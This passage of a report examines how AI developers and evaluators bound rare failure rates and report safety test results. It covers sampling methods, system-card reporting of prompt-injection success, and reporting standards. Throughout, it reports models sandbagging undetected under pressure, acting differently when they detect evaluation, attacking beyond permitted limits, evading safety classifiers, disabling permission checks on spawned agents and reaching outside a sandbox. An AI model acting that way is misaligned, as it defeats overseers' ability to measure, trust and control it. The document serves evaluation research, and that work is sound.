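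The calculation assumes that the model recognises tests at random. But a scenario with an unguarded password and a strong motive to use it probably looks more like a test than a request to fix a spelling mistake does. If the model recognises every scenario that offers a serious temptation, the unrecognised trials contain no serious temptation and set no useful limit, however many there are. The model's written reasoning may also reveal only some of its awareness of being tested, so the true value of a could be higher than 50.6%.

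A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make a result overstate the risk. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. If it attacked only because it had worked out that the targets were fake, the 12% would overstate the risk in real use. AISI raised this possibility and was running further experiments on it. But it also pointed to earlier incidents in which other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model could therefore damage real systems while treating them as simulated.

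### Deliberate underperformance

A model can get a clean result on a test of dangerous ability by sandbagging, even if it can do the task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra could sandbag in evaluations undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. The company also found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

This finding concerns what Astra can do under pressure. OpenAI notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it does not report that Astra sandbags of its own accord. Still, the finding weakens the common reassurance that no sandbagging was detected. If a monitor would miss sandbagging, that result is about equally likely whether or not the model sandbags, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

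The problem affects only low scores. OpenAI classed Astra at the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and sandbagging could not have produced that result. A finding that a model can't help with a biological weapon, for example, is more open to doubt. So is a low score from an honest model that had too few resources. In a separate study, AISI found that giving agents more computing power than standard evaluations allow changed both their measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

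### How far better evidence can close the gap

Clean results still have some value outside the test, despite these limits. Any use of past evidence assumes that new cases will resemble old ones, and testers can do a lot to make that assumption more plausible.

Evaluators can draw the trials from real use. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, and used a language model to simulate the tools. A monitor rated the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, which covers actions such as deleting cloud data without asking, and Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

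If the monitor were perfect and the tasks independent, the absence of level 4 flags would give an upper bound of 0.0055%, or one task in 18,000. This bound is much easier to apply to real use than the honeypot bound, because the tasks came from people doing their jobs. It still covers only a single turn of each conversation, with OpenAI staff as the users and simulated tools. OpenAI regards it as a better guide to risk inside the company than to safety in public use.

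The simulation was also fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart). Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, so openly expressed awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness might.

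Testers can also vary the conditions and treat each setting as a trial. If they choose ten settings at random from all those in which people will use a model, and it behaves well in each, the upper bound on the share of settings with a problem is 25.9%. Running a thousand trials in every setting would not lower that figure, but testing 100 settings would lower it to 2.95%. Nobody has a complete list of settings to draw from, so the calculation is more a guide to how testers should divide their effort than a real bound.

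Changing one condition at a time is useful even with few settings. AISI learned more about when Astra goes out of bounds by testing two sets of instructions than it would have from another 500 runs with either set. For jailbreaks, Kaur recommends reporting how much more often new kinds of attack succeed than familiar ones. OpenAI did part of this with Astra by using an attacker it had kept out of training to generate half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests. High refusal rates on those prompts are fairly good evidence that the model has learned more than a list of known attacks.

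A clean result also depends on the version of the model. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, which differs slightly from the released one. A new release differs more, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports on a successor that is already better at hacking. From Sol to Astra, the rate of out-of-bounds attacks fell from 55.4% to zero in one test and rose from 6.3% to 29.2% in another. A developer who applies a clean result to a new version needs evidence that the behaviour hasn't changed.

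Monitoring after release shows how people actually use a system, so the developer does not have to guess. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. A clean record from such monitoring can be the strongest evidence about ordinary failures in use, if the developer has measured how many real failures the monitor catches. However, the record comes too late to inform the first release, and it covers only past users, so future attackers may behave differently.

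Together, these methods can provide good evidence that a careless or overeager model will fail about as rarely in familiar uses as it did in tests. The evidence is moderate for new settings that resemble the tested ones, and weak for a model that behaves well only when it believes someone is watching. Realistic tests reduce the cues such a model could use, but a monitor provides little protection if the model can hide its intentions from it. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from Astra and wants ways to audit a model's alignment that do not depend on reading its reasoning.

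## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

Even if a test matches real use perfectly, real use will involve far more trials. A model that fails once in a million requests would get through 10,000 trials without a failure 99% of the time, but would fail about 1,000 times in a billion requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that at that scale, behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use.

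| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result in 10,000 trials | Failures expected in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 100 |

After 10,000 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.030%, which corresponds to up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials with no failures, thirty times the number that Kaur treats as a practical limit. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each trial than whether a failure occurred.

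### What one answer per prompt misses

Larsen found that one answer is an unreliable guide to whether a model will refuse a particular prompt. Three answers are not much better. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 10% of the time, three answers will all be harmless 73% of the time, while 50 answers will almost certainly include a harmful one.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 prompts from a public safety benchmark. With three answers per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. Broadwater then collected 20 to 100 answers per prompt, depending on how random the model's settings made the answers. Many prompts that had looked safe occasionally produced failures, and models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.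 For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilised only after 20 to 50 answers.

Broadwater also concludes that testing with few answers systematically underestimates risk. As with Larsen's tests, that conclusion doesn't follow for the average failure rate, but the study shows that three answers are too few to identify which prompts are safe.

Even 100 clean answers to a prompt leave an upper bound of 2.95% on the failure rate. Angell and colleagues collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, without using any jailbreak. For comparison, they also collected one answer per request with the randomness switched off.

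| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many answers, even a very good grader could produce misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that produced only harmless answers would appear to have failed at least once. However, the low figure for Olmo implies that the grader wrongly flagged no more than about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. False flags therefore probably don't explain the much higher figures for the Llama models, unless the grader is worse at judging their answers.

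### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the differences between queries to forecast failures in a much larger set of queries. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. A thousand queries might all get harmless answers, yet some could have an elicitation probability of one in a million and others one in ten thousand. The riskiest queries matter most, and a larger set will usually contain riskier ones.

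Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, explains why this growth can be predictable. Just as averages tend towards a bell curve, the maxima of large samples tend towards one of three shapes, for a wide range of starting distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the relevant shape is the Gumbel distribution, after converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

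ψ = −log(−log p)

The score has no upper limit, so a forecast can never exceed 100% when they convert it back. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the share of queries above a given score falls by the same factor with each equal step up in the score. The logarithm of that share is therefore a straight line:

log(share of queries above ψ) = c − dψ

Jones and colleagues fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test, using ordinary least squares. The riskiest of N queries should be at about the level that a share 1/N of queries exceeds, which gives

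ψ = (log N + c)/d

(The paper prints this last step with the constant's sign reversed, which does not follow from the line before.) Converting ψ back to a probability gives the forecast p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Under the formula, the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1% at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The same factor gives 10^−2.67 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for the riskiest of 100,000. If the top 0.1% had started at 10^−4.5, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3%, so a threefold difference in one measurement changes the forecast almost sixfold.

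The method needs elicitation probabilities far too small to measure by counting failures, so Jones and colleagues calculate them from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which are words or parts of words. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a particular sentence gives the chance that the model will write that sentence, even if it never does so in the test.

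They had a model generate 100,000 queries for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then calculated the probability that two Claude models and their untuned base versions would answer with a predetermined sentence or keyword. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000, and in one test for up to 500,000. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how often it chose, in multiple-choice questions, to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

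The table gives the typical error as a factor, converted from the average errors in the paper. The comparison method fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of using only the riskiest ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: highest elicitation probability | about 50 | about 240 |
| Dangerous substances: share of queries above a set probability | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
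| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one failure | about 20 | about 330 |
| Misaligned choices: highest probability, where none in the test exceeded 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts that cause one | 11 | 13,000 |

A factor of 50 is large, but the elicitation probabilities range over many orders of magnitude. The log-normal results show how badly a forecast can go wrong when it relies on typical queries. The Gumbel method was also less likely to underestimate the highest probability, which is the dangerous kind of error. It did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

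A specific sentence is only one of many ways to give harmful instructions, so its probability understates the risk. To check whether this mattered, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. This version of the method can't use a query with no observed failures, because the query's score would be minus infinity. When fewer than ten queries had produced a failure, the researchers increased the number of answers per query to 500. The best-of-N scaling law has a similar weakness.

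Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. This is optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, while their longest tests spanned about three, and their errors tended to grow the further they extrapolated. The forecasts also depend on future queries resembling the tested ones, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's refusals.

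### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling lets testers estimate a rare failure by sampling from an altered model in which it is common. They give each harmful answer a weight:

w = (probability of the answer under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)

They then add up the weights of the harmful answers and divide by the total number of samples, including the harmless ones. In the example below, the original model gives one of two harmful answers once in 10,000 tries, while the altered model does so half the time.

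| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Expected in 500 samples | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.006% | 40% | 0.00015 | 200 | 0.03 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.004% | 10% | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.02 |
| Refusals | 99.99% | 50% | not needed | 250 | 0 |

The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.01%. If testers had taken the 500 samples from the original model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

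The estimate is correct on average, but a poorly chosen altered model can make it far too low in most tests. Suppose the original model also gives a third harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model gives it only once in 100,000. The true failure rate is then 0.02%. About 199 tests in 200 will miss the third answer and produce a stable-looking estimate of roughly 0.01%, half the true rate. In the remaining test, that answer will have a weight of 10 and push the estimate above 2%.

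Angell and colleagues created the altered model with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it generates text. They compared this activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly removed that direction. They also mixed the altered model's token probabilities with the original's and switched back to the original after the first part of an answer. Both steps keep the two models close enough for the weights to stay manageable. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of each change.

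They report matching the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked the estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request on the same five open models, and most agreed well. In a smaller test of flattery and made-up facts, with 20 prompts for each, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size.

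However, the check is weak for the rarest failures. If a request fails once in 10,000 direct samples, the exact 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no failures in the direct samples. A request with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being left out, and almost all requests with much lower rates would be. The agreement therefore supports estimates down to roughly 1 in 1,000 much better than estimates of 1 in 10,000, and it doesn't test the far smaller estimates the method can also produce.

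Even an accurate estimate for one request may not apply to another wording of it. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4's estimated failure rate for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but 19% for its most harmful rewording. Testers can estimate the rate for many wordings and use the results to forecast the risk for new ones. The researchers did this with 30% of the rewritten requests and predicted the highest risks among the other 70% well. But they split the rewritten requests at random, so most of that 70% were probably rewordings of requests that also appeared in the 30%.

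### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Testers can also reach a rare failure through a series of more common events. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't need to build an altered one. They periodically pause to allocate more samples to partial answers that seem more likely to end in a failure, and use weights to correct for this oversampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a related technique to a model's internal activity.

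*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents a version for models that testers can reach only through their outputs. The method, RareTrap, generates prompts from lists of random numbers, using the vocabulary of a separate, openly available model. Testers send 1,000 prompts, score how extreme each answer is, and set a threshold that keeps the most extreme tenth. They make small changes to these prompts, reject any new prompt whose answer scores below the threshold, and repeat the process with a higher threshold. Multiplying together the shares that pass each step estimates the probability of the final event.

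For example, the researchers estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would produce at least 20,000 tokens. A tenth of the first answers had at least 878 tokens. Among prompts that passed this threshold, a tenth led to answers of at least 1,719 tokens, and a tenth of the next group led to at least 8,118. In the last group, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The process took 3,700 answers. The same number of ordinary samples would have contained about one answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

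RareTrap has so far measured only repetitive or very long answers, in ten open models and, for length alone, two commercial models. These behaviours suit the method because length and repetition vary by degree, so testers can approach the extreme gradually. They can't do this when a model either refuses or complies. Testers could ask a grader for a more detailed harm score, but many answers would get the same score, and Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can bias the estimate. The search could also miss a failure that depends on one exact phrase, since similar prompts might show no sign of it.

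The estimates also depend heavily on which artificial prompts are used. For one Nvidia model, the estimated chance of an overlong answer was 54.5% when the prompts came from its own vocabulary and 0.93% when they came from another model's. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Sonnet 4.6, which suggests they were not typical requests. Eshra and colleagues state that the results are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". The results are better suited to comparing models on the same prompts.

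In each of four set-ups, the researchers ran RareTrap five times and compared the average with direct sampling. All four averages fell within the 95% interval from the direct samples. The researchers limit their accuracy claims to the range these comparisons cover, although the method can produce estimates for much rarer events.

### A proven lower bound

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the failure rate for a single prompt without relying on a random sample that happens to include a failure. The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and an answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. A program explores part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true failure rate can't be lower than that total,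 because unexplored branches can only add to it.

The program uses the model's internal activity to decide which branches to explore first. If this guidance is poor, the program finds fewer harmful answers and the bound is lower, but still valid. The proof assumes that a harmful partial answer stays harmful whatever follows. This assumption is reasonable for dangerous instructions, but less reasonable for a false statement that the model corrects in its next sentence.

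In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. Direct sampling found no harmful answers, so the lower bound on the probability of one was zero and the exact upper bound was 5.2%. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the tree search raised the lower bound to about 1 in 2.4 million. At those settings, a billion identical requests would therefore produce at least 425 harmful answers on average. The upper bound stayed at 5.2% because the tree search does not lower it.

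A proven lower bound can therefore show that a failure is possible, but not that it is rare. The bound can also be too low to matter, as with a similar request to Phi-4, where the best one was about 3 in 100 trillion. Most of the experiments used a crude keyword grader. In one, an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three network tools, so the proof shows only that the model could name one of them.

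### What each method needs and how it can fail

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Outputs | Trials are independent and resemble use | Rare failures do not appear |
| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many outputs per query | The riskiest queries follow the fitted line | Ten unusual queries, or a change in what users send |
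| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | The altered model produces all important kinds of failure | A common kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces |
| Stepwise search (Eshra and colleagues) | Outputs | Moderate cases lead to severe ones | Isolated failures, tied scores or unrealistic prompts |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Model weights | A harmful partial answer stays harmful | A bound too low to be useful, or a crude grader |

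An outside evaluator with access only to a commercial model's outputs can use direct sampling, the stepwise search or the more expensive form of forecasting. A developer can use all five methods on its own model. The choice also depends on which failure rate is needed. Importance sampling and the tree search estimate how often one prompt fails when a model answers it repeatedly, while the stepwise search estimates how often prompts from a chosen source lead to a failure. A claim about a billion uses has to account for variation in both prompts and answers, so Angell and colleagues combine importance sampling with forecasting.

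The methods also differ in how safe they are to run. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which applies the forecasting method to AI agents, points out that importance sampling and stepwise methods deliberately cause many failures during testing. This is a minor problem when the failure is a harmful paragraph in a log, but could be serious if an agent has access to real accounts. Forecasting is safer then because it relies on measurements taken before the worst failures occur.

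### When an estimate should replace "none observed"

None of these papers gives a rule for when an estimated rate should replace a clean result, but the limit that Eshra and colleagues put on their own claims is a good starting point. An estimate can replace "none observed" as the main finding if testers can give an interval for it and have compared the method with direct sampling on the same model, for failures about as rare. Suppose 500 ordinary samples produce no failures, but importance sampling estimates a rate of 1 in 1,000, and 10,000 direct samples on similar requests confirm that the method works at that level. "None observed" would then mainly reflect the small number of ordinary samples. The summary should still state how many ordinary samples were taken, so that readers can see what was counted and what was calculated.

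If the tree search finds a harmful answer and a person agrees that it is harmful, the testers know that the model can produce it. They should then also stop reporting "none observed", even if the answer's exact rate is uncertain. They can report the proven lower bound alongside the upper bound from direct sampling.

An extrapolation beyond the checked range should be reported alongside the clean result, not in place of it. If a forecast of 1,000 failures in a billion uses is off by a factor of 20, the true number could be anywhere from 50 to 20,000. Errors of that size were typical of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, who extrapolated much less far. The forecast is still useful for deciding whether to test further or how closely to monitor the model after release.

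Testers should be especially careful with an extrapolation that looks reassuring. After 10,000 trials without a failure, an unchecked estimate of one failure in ten million does not justify lowering the upper bound of 0.030%. An alarming estimate needs less support before someone acts on it, because testers can often check it with little effort by sampling more answers to the riskiest prompts. When Angell and colleagues did this with the rewordings they had rated most harmful, harmful answers appeared sooner.

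An importance sampling estimate of exactly zero shows only that no failures appeared in the samples. For one request to Qwen2.5 7B, the method estimated a failure rate of 0.0, while a slightly reworded version had an estimated rate of 14%. The rule of three can't be used to get an upper bound on the original model's failure rate from such a result, because the samples came from the altered model.

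## How results are reported now and what a full report contains

In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published about prompt injection. No two had reported it the same way, so a buyer couldn't tell from the documents which company's model was hardest to attack.

### Four developers, four kinds of result

Anthropic had published the most. Its 244-page system card for Claude Opus 4.8 covers prompt injection in tool use, coding, computer use and the browser. The browser test has 129 environments, and Anthropic also used it for Opus 5. When Opus 4.8 used extended thinking, 31.5% of injection attempts in this test succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. Anthropic also gave the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded. For the other three settings, it gave success rates at several limits on the number of attempts.

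OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had one figure, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The previous model scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, this small drop means that the share that succeeded rose from about 0.2% to 3.7%, at least a fourteenfold increase even after rounding. On the same assumption, OpenAI must have tried at least 400 attacks on the previous model, because one success in fewer than 400 would have produced a lower score. Reports should state the number of attacks so that readers don't have to deduce it.

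Google claimed stronger resistance for Gemini 3 but gave no number. Meta published results for a set of guardrails, not a model. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, the guardrails reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. The lower figure can't be a simple share of the 97 tasks, because one task would be 1.0% and two would be 2.1%. Meta must have counted something else, such as individual attacks, or averaged several runs.

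VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's 31.5% was the highest rate any of the four had published, and that it looks bad mainly because the others published nothing comparable. This gives developers a reason to publish less. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat any setting without a published rate as untested, which would weaken that incentive.

In July, Anthropic published the IPI benchmark results mentioned earlier, which gave comparable figures for three of the four developers. Besides Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Schneier lists success rates within 15 attempts of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The rates use the same unit and the same limit on attempts, but buyers had to learn OpenAI's and Meta's results from a competitor.

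### Counts, percentages and margins in newer documents

Reporting can vary as much within one document as between companies. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports the Firefox exploit test described earlier, with five trials in each of 50 crash categories. Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits in the 250 trials and got partway in 33. Claude Mythos 5 produced 221 full exploits and serves as a positive control.

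From these figures, a reader can calculate an upper bound on Sonnet 5's rate of full exploits, which is 1.2% if the trials are independent. If the five trials in each category are closely related, the reader can count the 50 categories instead and get an upper bound of 5.8% on the share of categories in which five trials would produce an exploit.

Anthropic ran those trials with its safeguards off. For Sonnet 5 with safeguards on, it reports only that the model "scored a 0" on this test and two others. These were apparently ordinary runs of the benchmarks, so the zeros show that the filters stopped direct requests, but not whether they would stop an attacker who disguises the requests.

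In the same card, Anthropic reports percentages and margins for harmful requests but not the number of prompts. On claude.ai, for example, Sonnet 5's responses were harmless 99.20% of the time (± 0.07 percentage points). In the child safety results, Sonnet 5 scored 99.95% (± 0.05%) without a system prompt, while Claude Fable 5 scored 100% with no margin, as in the election test described earlier.

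The table doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can only try to estimate it from the margins of error. If Anthropic used the standard formula, the child safety margins imply anything from about 2,000 trials for one model to nearly 10,000 for another. Anthropic combined results from two modes for some models, which could explain a twofold difference, and rounding adds more uncertainty. The upper bound on the failure rate behind Fable 5's 100% could therefore be 0.03% or 0.15%.

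OpenAI's short safety overview for GPT-6 Astra leaves out counts that appear in the full card. In the overview, OpenAI writes that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The full card gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, which is strong evidence of a difference. But "half as many" could also describe one flag against two, which would be no evidence of a difference. The overview also describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection and gives no figure.

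Showing that one model is safer than another takes a particularly large test. Kaur calculates that if an older model fails on 1% of prompts and a newer one on 0.5%, a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts has a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested whether the model, released in November, would break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep it away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. Because the number of scenarios is known, readers can tell that the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is only about four scenarios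 and could easily be due to chance, but that the improvement on Mythos 5.1 is too large to be.

| Result | Number of trials | Can a reader calculate a bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser attacks: success rates per attempt and per environment | 129 environments, ten attempts each | Yes |
| GPT-5.5, attacks on connectors: score of 0.963 | Not given | No |
| Gemini 3, prompt injection: stronger resistance claimed | Not given | No |
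| Meta's guardrails: 1.75% | 97 tasks, but the rate uses some other unit | No |
| Sonnet 5, Firefox: no full exploits | 250 | Yes |
| Sonnet 5, harmful requests: 99.20% (± 0.07%) harmless | Not given | Only roughly, from the margin |
| Astra overview, coding tasks: half as many flags as Sol | More than 54,000 | No, but the full card gives the counts |
| Mythos 5.2, sandbox: 3.1% | More than 1,800 | Yes |

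Kaur found even less in her own review of nine public documents from frontier developers. Only one endpoint, meaning one reported measure, had both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. It is probably the Claude 2 result described earlier. None of the documents reported how closely the trials were related. Kaur describes the review as preliminary and left the full audit for separate publication.

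Newer cards are somewhat better than that finding suggests. Anthropic's Firefox test has exact counts, and so do the outside evaluators' results in OpenAI's Astra card, such as AISI's 60 in 499. However, the Firefox test measures ability rather than how often a model gives harmful answers, and that rate is still the result most likely to appear as a bare percentage.

### What "0%" and "no evidence of" leave out

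A reported rate of 0% doesn't rule out failures, because the developer may have rounded it. Astra's 34 flags in 54,218 tasks are 0.06%, and Sol's 73 are 0.13%. Both rates round to 0% as whole percentages and to 0.1% at one decimal place, which hides the difference between the models.

The number of trials can show whether a reported 0% means no failures. If percentages are rounded to the nearest whole number, a single failure can appear as 0% only when there were more than 200 trials, so 0% of 129 scenarios must mean there were no failures. Without the number of trials and the rounding rule, a reader can't rule out dozens of failures.

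A rate with an upper limit can be just as hard to interpret. In the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled, in "fewer than 0.01%" of monitored completions. That is fewer than ten cases if Anthropic monitored 100,000 completions, but there could have been almost 10,000 if it monitored 100 million. The percentage describes the risk per completion, but anyone investigating incidents or judging their total harm needs the count.

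Results stated in words can leave out even more. In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic repeats its Fable 5.1 claim of no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but doesn't say how long anyone searched or how many candidate jailbreaks they examined. The claim could be true whether the search took an afternoon or thousands of hours. OpenAI's overview reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, but doesn't describe a test for this.

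"No instances found" is slightly more informative because it implies that someone searched. Anthropic used a similar phrase for sandbagging and overtly malicious actions by Mythos 5.1, and named its method, monitoring during internal use. Readers still need to know how many completions the monitor covered, what share of real cases it would have caught, and how many flagged cases reviewers dismissed.

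These gaps are easy to fill in a sentence or two. Willison (2026) reported that 6,000 attempts had failed in a public prompt-injection challenge, and added that this was no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. A reader can work out that the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.05% per attempt, if the attempts were independent, and knows why that bound might not apply to an expert.

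Anthropic also classed one result as inconclusive instead of as a pass or a failure. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk of harmful manipulation. But the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to be informative, and the targets of the manipulation were simulated. The same label would suit many results that show no problem but come from tests that are too small or too easy.

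### What proposed standards require

Kaur proposes a template for reporting a red-team result with no failures, which developers would complete once for each model and category of harm. Its 22 fields include the unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of answers per prompt, and two upper bounds, one of which allows for related trials. Others cover the positive control, the likelihood ratio, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect, and how success rates change with new kinds of attack.

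In the last field, developers state whether they suspect the failure is too rare for any affordable test to rule out. Kaur thinks that if they do, they should say that clean results can't establish safety for that category and name the evidence they are relying on instead. This would be more honest than running a slightly larger benchmark each year.

Completing the template properly would require new measurements, at least the first time. Kaur writes that developers already hold all the data it requires, which is true of the counts, but developers can't get the detection rate or the correlation between trials from a clean test.

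McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a broader standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has more than 20 questions about the threat, the test, the grading, the model, the results and their interpretation, and comes with a three-page template. The standard covers only how well developers report a test, so a poor test could meet it, but readers could more easily see that it was poor.

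The two proposals complement each other:

| Item | Kaur's template | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Exact number of independent trials | Number of test items and runs |
| Number of failures | Exact whole number | Not required if the report gives representative statistics |
| Uncertainty | Exact upper bound, plus one for related trials | Some measure of uncertainty |
| Grader | Covered only indirectly, by the positive control | Description of the grader, and agreement with other graders |
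| Model and safeguards | Model only | Exact version, and the safeguards active during the test |
| Positive control | Required | Not required |
| Meaning of the result | Strongest claim the test supports | Results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out |

Neither proposal has a dedicated field for the attempt budget. Kaur's template includes the number of answers per prompt, which is close to that budget when an attacker repeats the same request. That number is less suitable when an attacker revises each attempt, so reports on such attacks should state the budget separately.

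Current cards can still leave unclear which results would rule an ability in or out, the question STREAM raises. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Mythos 5.2 card, the blogger thezvi repeatedly asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. One of Anthropic's risk thresholds depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of its research, and Anthropic believed that internal use of the model had not done so. The review cites an estimated speed-up of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Because the interval includes 2, the estimate can't show that the pace was below the threshold. According to thezvi, Anthropic announced the day after the release that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

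The test conditions can be unclear even when a developer reports them at length. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity in each transcript of a behavioural audit. In 43% of the transcripts, evaluation awareness scored at least 6 out of 10, which Anthropic defines as awareness connected to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls the wording confusing and objects that the system card gives little or no indication of how awareness changed the behaviour. If awareness made the model behave better, the audit understates the risk, so it would be useful to also report the failure rates with and without signs of awareness.

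In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues noted that companies test for dangerous abilities under the European Union's code of practice and voluntary commitments to the White House, but found no widely used standard for documenting those tests. A year later, VentureBeat reported that the industry still had no standard for measuring prompt injection.

### How medicine reports harms

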